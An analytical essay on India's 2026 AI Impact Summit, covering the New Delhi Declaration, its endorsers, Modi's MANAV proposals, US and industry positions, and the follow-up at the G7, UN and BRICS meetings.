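Much depends on what the government counts as training. One existing scheme offers school pupils 15-hour modules, and the state could probably reach millions of people with courses of that length. They might learn to use AI tools well and spot some mistakes, but they would not learn to design a new model. The IndiaAI Mission separately plans to support 500 doctoral students and 13,000 others, but it had given fellowships to only a little over 200 students by July 2025. Subbarao told Singh that India is short of frontier researchers and that general AI literacy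 programmes cannot fill the gap.

Training is also Modi's main answer to the fear that AI will destroy jobs in IT services. Indian IT companies often charge foreign clients by the number of people working on a project, so they could lose income as AI does more of the programming. PIB says India's technology and AI sector employs over 6 million people.

Modi told ANI that AI was transforming the IT industry, not replacing it, and cited projections that the industry could reach $400 billion by 2030. He argued that past technologies had changed work without ending it. Radhakrishnan made a similar point in August, recalling that people had once feared computers but the IT industry went on to create many jobs.

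The projection is for revenue, though, which can grow while employment falls. The industry earned about $280 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by roughly 40% to reach $400 billion. If AI lets each employee do 60% more work at the same prices, companies could reach Modi's figure with about an eighth fewer people. The historical argument is also weaker for AI than for computers, because computers created work that only people could do, such as writing software, while AI can do some of the new tasks itself.

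### Foreign chips, clouds and models

The strongest objection to the slogan is that much of what companies would use to "design and develop in India" comes from abroad. The IT ministry acknowledged in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country" (TelecomTalk, *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). India's suppliers have bought from several brands, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. This protects them if one company runs short, but these five are all American, so one US export decision could affect all five.

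The government replies that it is building a domestic chip industry. By August it had approved 12 semiconductor projects, with promised investment of 1.64 trillion rupees, and three had begun commercial production. These projects mostly package chips or make older types, which are useful for cars and appliances but cannot replace advanced GPUs. An Indian-designed GPU is further off. In November, Vaishnaw said the government was still finalising its plan for one, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. A foreign factory would probably have to make it at first.

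Sarvam became the focus of the argument over models. The government had given it subsidised computing and planned to take a 1–2% stake in return (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*). Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models in the same week that its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign AI (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). Critics online asked what had become of the company's mission.

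Raghavan and his co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that private investors had paid for the chips behind Token Factory and that the revenue would help fund Sarvam's own models. They also said that customers' data would stay in India. The government denied any misuse of its support, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

These are good answers to the complaint about public money, but Sarvam's customers will still depend on Chinese companies for the next version of each model. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan put more of the blame on policy, arguing that the government had picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry they need, and that this had shaped Sarvam's choices.

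### The robot dog

A more embarrassing argument about foreign technology had already broken out at the summit's exhibition. Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, displayed a robot dog it called Orion, and a staff member told the state broadcaster that the university's centre of excellence had developed it. Viewers recognised the robot as a Go2, a commercially available model from the Chinese company Unitree, and the organisers ordered the university to leave its stall.

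The university first denied claiming to have built the robot. It then apologised, blamed a poorly informed representative, and said students used the robot for learning. Opposition politicians said the episode had made India a laughing stock.

One stall is weak evidence about Indian AI research, and there is nothing wrong with teaching students on a Chinese robot. Sarvam similarly builds a business on DeepSeek, but it tells its customers whose model they are using.

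## Whether the summit was a turning point

In his Mann Ki Baat radio broadcast of 22 February 2026, Modi said the summit "proved to be a turning point" in how the world will use AI, according to PMIndia's English text. As evidence, he described two exhibits that he said had greatly impressed visiting leaders, but he did not mention the robot dog.

One exhibit was Amul's AI assistant, which helps dairy farmers treat sick animals and track their herds. The other involved the Sushrut Samhita, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on medicine and surgery. Software cleaned up images of the manuscript and converted them into machine-readable text. An AI avatar then read the text, and the exhibitors showed how software could translate it into Indian and foreign languages. Modi also mentioned the three new Indian models and called the event the biggest AI summit ever.

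The summit was a turning point if it changed something that would not have changed anyway. These products were built before it opened, so they are evidence of what Indian developers could already do. Modi's claim was about how people use AI, and that use was already spreading quickly around the world. Kratsios (2026), the White House's science and technology director, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. A visiting minister may have commissioned an assistant like Amul's after the summit, but Modi gave no such example, and it was probably too early for one.

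In the broadcast, Modi warned listeners about "digital arrest", a fraud in which callers pose as officials and frighten people into paying. He advised them to stay alert and to update bank details only through official channels. He did not mention MANAV or global standards, and he did not connect the fraud with cloned voices or with the authenticity labels he had proposed three days earlier.

India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting restored MANAV in its booklet for the episode, *Mann ki Baat* (2026), printing the five principles on the first page under the title "MANAV: India's AI Vision for Innovation". In his signed article for foreign newspapers, Modi instead called it a framework for AI governance. Only the article's version, a proposal about rules, gives other governments something to adopt.

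### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's formal result, the New Delhi Declaration, came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than many people had expected (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It has seven pillars, or "chakras", and the governments acknowledge at least one initiative under each. The table is based on the Ministry of External Affairs' text.

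| Pillar | Initiative | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions | Take note of it |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognise its development |
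| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Take note of its development |
| Human Capital | Principles for retraining workers; a playbook on workforce development | Take note of them |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | Recognise that the principles would guide them; take note of the playbook |

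The word "voluntary" appears under every pillar. The firmest promise is in the preamble, where the governments say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, while respecting national sovereignty. This promise sets no task, deadline or measure, so nobody could show that a government had broken it.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that analysts had expected no binding steps, given the summit's broad subject and the vague promises at earlier summits. Voluntary initiatives can still be useful. A small country's health ministry could take a test for medical chatbots from the Trusted AI Commons instead of paying experts to write one. But it could do so even if its government had never endorsed the Declaration, since the collection is meant to be open to all.

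### From 88 endorsers to 92

More countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after the summit. On 21 February, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, the state broadcaster, 2026) reported 88 endorsers, which according to Daily Sabah were 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91.

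The Ministry of External Affairs' list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. Colombia is probably the latest addition. An older copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), has 89 names and lacks Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

*The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), a headline in the government's magazine New India Samachar, goes further than any of these counts. Ninety countries are slightly less than half of the UN's 193 members, although most of the world's people live in them. Ninety is still a clear increase on the 58 that signed in Paris.

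India had hoped to speak for the Global South, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the text, compared with all 27 EU members. Nigeria and South Africa were not among them. Some countries may be missing because a small foreign ministry did not have time to clear the text, rather than because they refused. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel, so it probably contained little that any government would want to oppose.

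### Which of Modi's proposals are in the text?

The Declaration does not mention MANAV, a global compact, deepfakes, watermarks or labels. On 19 February, the date the Declaration gives for the gathering, Modi called for global standards on AI-made content. As host, his government was in a better position than any other to put them in the text.

The governments echo the principle of Accessible and Inclusive most clearly when they recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that every country can develop and use AI. They echo National Sovereignty less clearly. A promise to respect each other's sovereignty protects governments' freedom to make their own policies, but it gives nobody a right over data.

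The other three principles are harder to find in the Declaration. It contains general support for trustworthy AI and "appropriate policy frameworks", which falls short of ethical guidelines or robust oversight. Nolan lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the Declaration's aims, but the ministry's text doesn't contain the words "ethical" or "transparency".

The Declaration also does not assign anyone to write a standard. The closest thing to one is the collection of benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons. A benchmark might be 500 questions that measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in Swahili. To turn it into a standard, somebody would have to decide how many mistakes are too many and which developers must take the test, and the governments decided neither.

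India may have left its more demanding ideas out of the text because it wanted as many endorsers as possible. Any of those ideas could have made the text harder for the United States to accept.

### How the United States could endorse it

Michael Kratsios led the American delegation and told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He mainly argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and must therefore be local. He also argued that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He worried that governments would use safety as an excuse to centralise control. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left unused for decades out of fear.

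He did support some regulation. He wanted rules for each sector and use of AI, and said that regulatory and other frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust. India's own guidelines take a similar approach.

The argument for local rules is stronger for welfare software, whose mistakes harm people in the country that uses it, than for a fake flood video that crosses a border or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company. Common rules also do not always protect established companies. For example, an airline can enter a foreign market more easily when both countries follow ICAO's standards.

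The Declaration did not conflict with this position because it creates no rules and no institution to enforce them. It also recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the text is about spreading AI. Kratsios had dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The Declaration covers energy efficiency without mentioning climate, which probably made it easier to accept than the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

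Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement might show that the United States is somewhat open to voluntary cooperation. It could equally mean that Washington saw no disadvantage in signing. The US response to a text with specific commitments, such as sharing test results, would distinguish between the two.

The US government does want some standards. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would help develop standards for AI agents. Kratsios wanted industry to lead the work and objected to "imposing global standards". If most of the world's leading developers follow the American standards anyway, other countries could end up with common rules they had little part in writing.

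### "They build it; it's yours"

Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He wanted countries to buy the best available chips, data centres and models now, while their own companies developed alternatives. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. He promised that American firms would build the infrastructure and told countries that "it's yours".

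He announced several programmes to support such purchases. American development and export banks would offer finance, and the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A National Champions Initiative would include other countries' leading AI companies in the packages the United States sells abroad. Poor countries may find these offers more useful than the Declaration, which provides no funding, but the offers are for American technology.

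Modi and Kratsios both want countries to control their sensitive data. They differ more over dependence on suppliers. Suppose Kenya's health ministry buys an American-built data centre for a service that answers nurses' questions. If the service runs there on an open-weight model, the ministry can keep it going even if relations with Washington worsen, at least until the chips wear out. If the data centre passes the questions to a closed model in California, the ministry cannot guarantee that the service will keep working, even though it owns the data centre. The American government demonstrated the risk in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

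Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had warned the summit about this in February. Nolan quoted him as saying that every organisation needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the events of June supported it.

Brookings partly agrees with Kratsios. Its researchers, with the Centre for European Policy Studies, concluded that most countries cannot build every layer of AI technology themselves. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and insists that their products work together. They cite India's strategy as a good example because it builds on existing public infrastructure and serves many languages. Following their advice, Kenya could buy the American data centre but should make sure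 it can also run models from France, China or India.

### What the companies promised

At the summit, AI companies, including leading foreign developers and Indian ones, made separate promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Nolan, they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to do more testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South.

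The testing commitment is the summit's most practical result for MANAV's principle of wide access. If companies published the results, a state government could check whether a speech system worked for farmers who speak Odia before paying for it. The usage figures would be valuable too, though each company will have some choice over which ones to publish.

Neither commitment limits what a company may build. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Those promises were also voluntary, but they dealt directly with dangerous models.

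Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". He complained that none of this reached the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety.

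### The G7 in June

Modi took his call for common standards to the G7 summit in Evian in June. India isn't a member, so he could make suggestions as a guest but had no vote on what the group adopted. The Indian government's accounts record his requests but don't show that the members accepted them.

The G7 had already addressed some of Modi's proposals in 2023, when its members agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process. The code's recommendations include using watermarks or similar techniques where feasible and helping to develop international technical standards. Any later G7 statement in favour of watermarks would therefore reflect the Hiroshima process at least as much as the New Delhi summit.

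The process also has a version of Modi's "glass box". The OECD runs a framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about their safety practices, and anyone can compare the answers. Brookings reported in March that the OECD was working on a second version. The framework improves transparency, but the companies describe themselves, so it does not meet Modi's demand that outsiders be able to verify the rules. The United States is also one of the seven, and the group works by consensus, so binding standards would require the United States to change its position.

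### The UN in July

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The forum is open to all member states and grew out of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. Kratsios had singled it out in New Delhi as an example of international meetings with "a general atmosphere of fear".

India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, took the opposite view, calling the UN the right place to build consensus on AI, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). He set out three principles: preserving human oversight, upholding human rights and preventing misuse. He also said that developing countries needed help to close "glaring capacity gaps" before they could play a meaningful part in making rules.

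The minister said the New Delhi summit had reflected his three principles. Modi's remarks that week partly reflected them, since he argued for human control and against deepfakes. But the New Delhi Declaration does not mention human oversight, human rights or misuse. The principles are closer to the global compact Modi described to ANI, which included human oversight and bans on harmful uses.

MANAV does not appear in ANI's report of the speech or in IANS's account in Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In both, the minister describes India's approach with an older slogan, "AI for All". Short news reports can leave things out, but the speech would have been an obvious place to explain MANAV if India had been promoting it as a model for other countries.

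The minister told delegates that the Dialogue was "a deciding forum". His ministry described it more modestly, as a way to complement other initiatives and build skills in developing countries. The meeting also received the annual report of a new UN scientific panel on AI, which could give governments a shared account of the evidence before they negotiate. The UN had initiated both the Dialogue and the panel before the New Delhi summit, so little of this can be credited to the summit.

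### BRICS in May and September

BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, gave India its best chance to win support from governments that share its suspicion of Western dominance. India chaired the group in 2026. According to PMIndia, Modi had already asked BRICS leaders in 2025 for global standards to verify digital content, and he invited them to the AI summit in the same speech.

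BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reported that they congratulated India on the AI summit and acknowledged the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China had used the 2025 conference to propose a global AI organisation, so India was not the only member with plans for AI governance.

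The ministers called for cooperation against AI-made deepfakes, which they listed with malicious software, data breaches and hate speech. They also encouraged countries to consider joining the UN's convention on cybercrime. These measures resemble the prohibitions in Modi's compact more than his labels, because they aim to catch offenders rather than inform viewers. But disagreements over the Iran war had prevented a joint communiqué, so India published the results as a chair's statement, which is weaker evidence of what the other members accepted.

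The leaders did agree on a declaration on 12 September. It is also called the New Delhi Declaration, but it is a separate text of 140 paragraphs on subjects from war to farming. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, mentions AI in one sentence, reporting that the leaders see "immense opportunities" in it for economic growth and sustainable development. In the declaration, the leaders also support further cooperation on AI and a proposed repository of digital public infrastructure.

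The repository fairly closely matches Modi's offer to share India's experience with Aadhaar and UPI. The rest is general support for AI, much like the February text. Zhang doesn't mention content standards, a compact or MANAV, but such a short summary of a long document may have left them out.

MANAV was not in the text that 90 countries endorsed in February, and India's minister does not seem to have used it in Geneva, so India has given other governments little occasion to adopt it. Another government may still have used the acronym in a speech or a bilateral agreement.

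### Geneva in 2027

The governments in New Delhi left Switzerland, the next host, very little to follow up. They wrote that they looked forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but they did not mention the next summit in the Declaration or ask anyone to report to it.

Each host has chosen its own theme so far, so Modi's proposals will reach the Geneva agenda only if Switzerland wants them there or India and others press for them. Content labels would be a sensible place to start, because India, the EU and China already have overlapping rules on them. The governments could give one technical body a year to write a common method for platforms to check each other's watermarks. Even this modest decision would go further than anything in the New Delhi text.

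### A trade fair or a wider table?

Brookings, whose researchers attended, called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Nolan reported a similar feeling among attendees, and some policymakers saw the event as continuing the move from governance to commerce that began in Paris.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, defended the open format as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings put attendance at 300,000, while Daily Sabah reported tens of thousands. Both figures far exceed attendance at the Bletchley Park summit, where a small group met in private. The trade fair may have done more than the Declaration to bring about the change Modi claimed, because people who try a product are more likely to use it than people who read a communiqué. But nobody has shown that the visitors went on to use AI differently.

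The prominence of companies at the summit raised the worry that they had equal standing with governments. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, said that the photo opportunities alone made the summit look as if it was about Silicon Valley's impact in India. Only states and international organisations could endorse the Declaration, but companies made the most specific promises of the week. Governments need companies to take part because the companies own the models and know most about them. Airlines and shipowners also advise ICAO and the IMO, where governments vote on rules that the industry then has to follow, but the New Delhi summit had no rules to vote on.

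Safety was part of the programme. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. Other sessions dealt with how to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks. Brakel's complaint about the outcome is still fair, because although the Declaration has a pillar on security and trust, it does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance".

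The strongest argument for the summit as a turning point is that it was the first in the series held in a developing country and that both the United States and China endorsed the result, which had not happened in Paris. But both countries had already signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. The New Delhi summit restored agreement between the two AI powers, but on a less demanding text.

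Nolan reported that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that many people wanted a coalition of middle powers to challenge them. Surman saw "real hunger" for AI that is open-source and culturally adapted. But no such coalition emerged, and on the sidelines of the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing chip supplies and countering Chinese AI. Joining was reasonable for a country that buys its GPUs from American companies, but it makes India a less obvious leader for countries that want independence from both powers.

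Defenders can also credit the summit with shifting the world's attention from the dangers of AI to its uses, but Kratsios traced that shift to Vice President J. D. Vance's speech in Paris a year earlier, and he was not convinced that the summits' new names were much more than "cosmetic". Attention did not stay on AI's uses, either. By October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, both the European Commission and the Indian ministry that had helped host the summit were working on AI safety.
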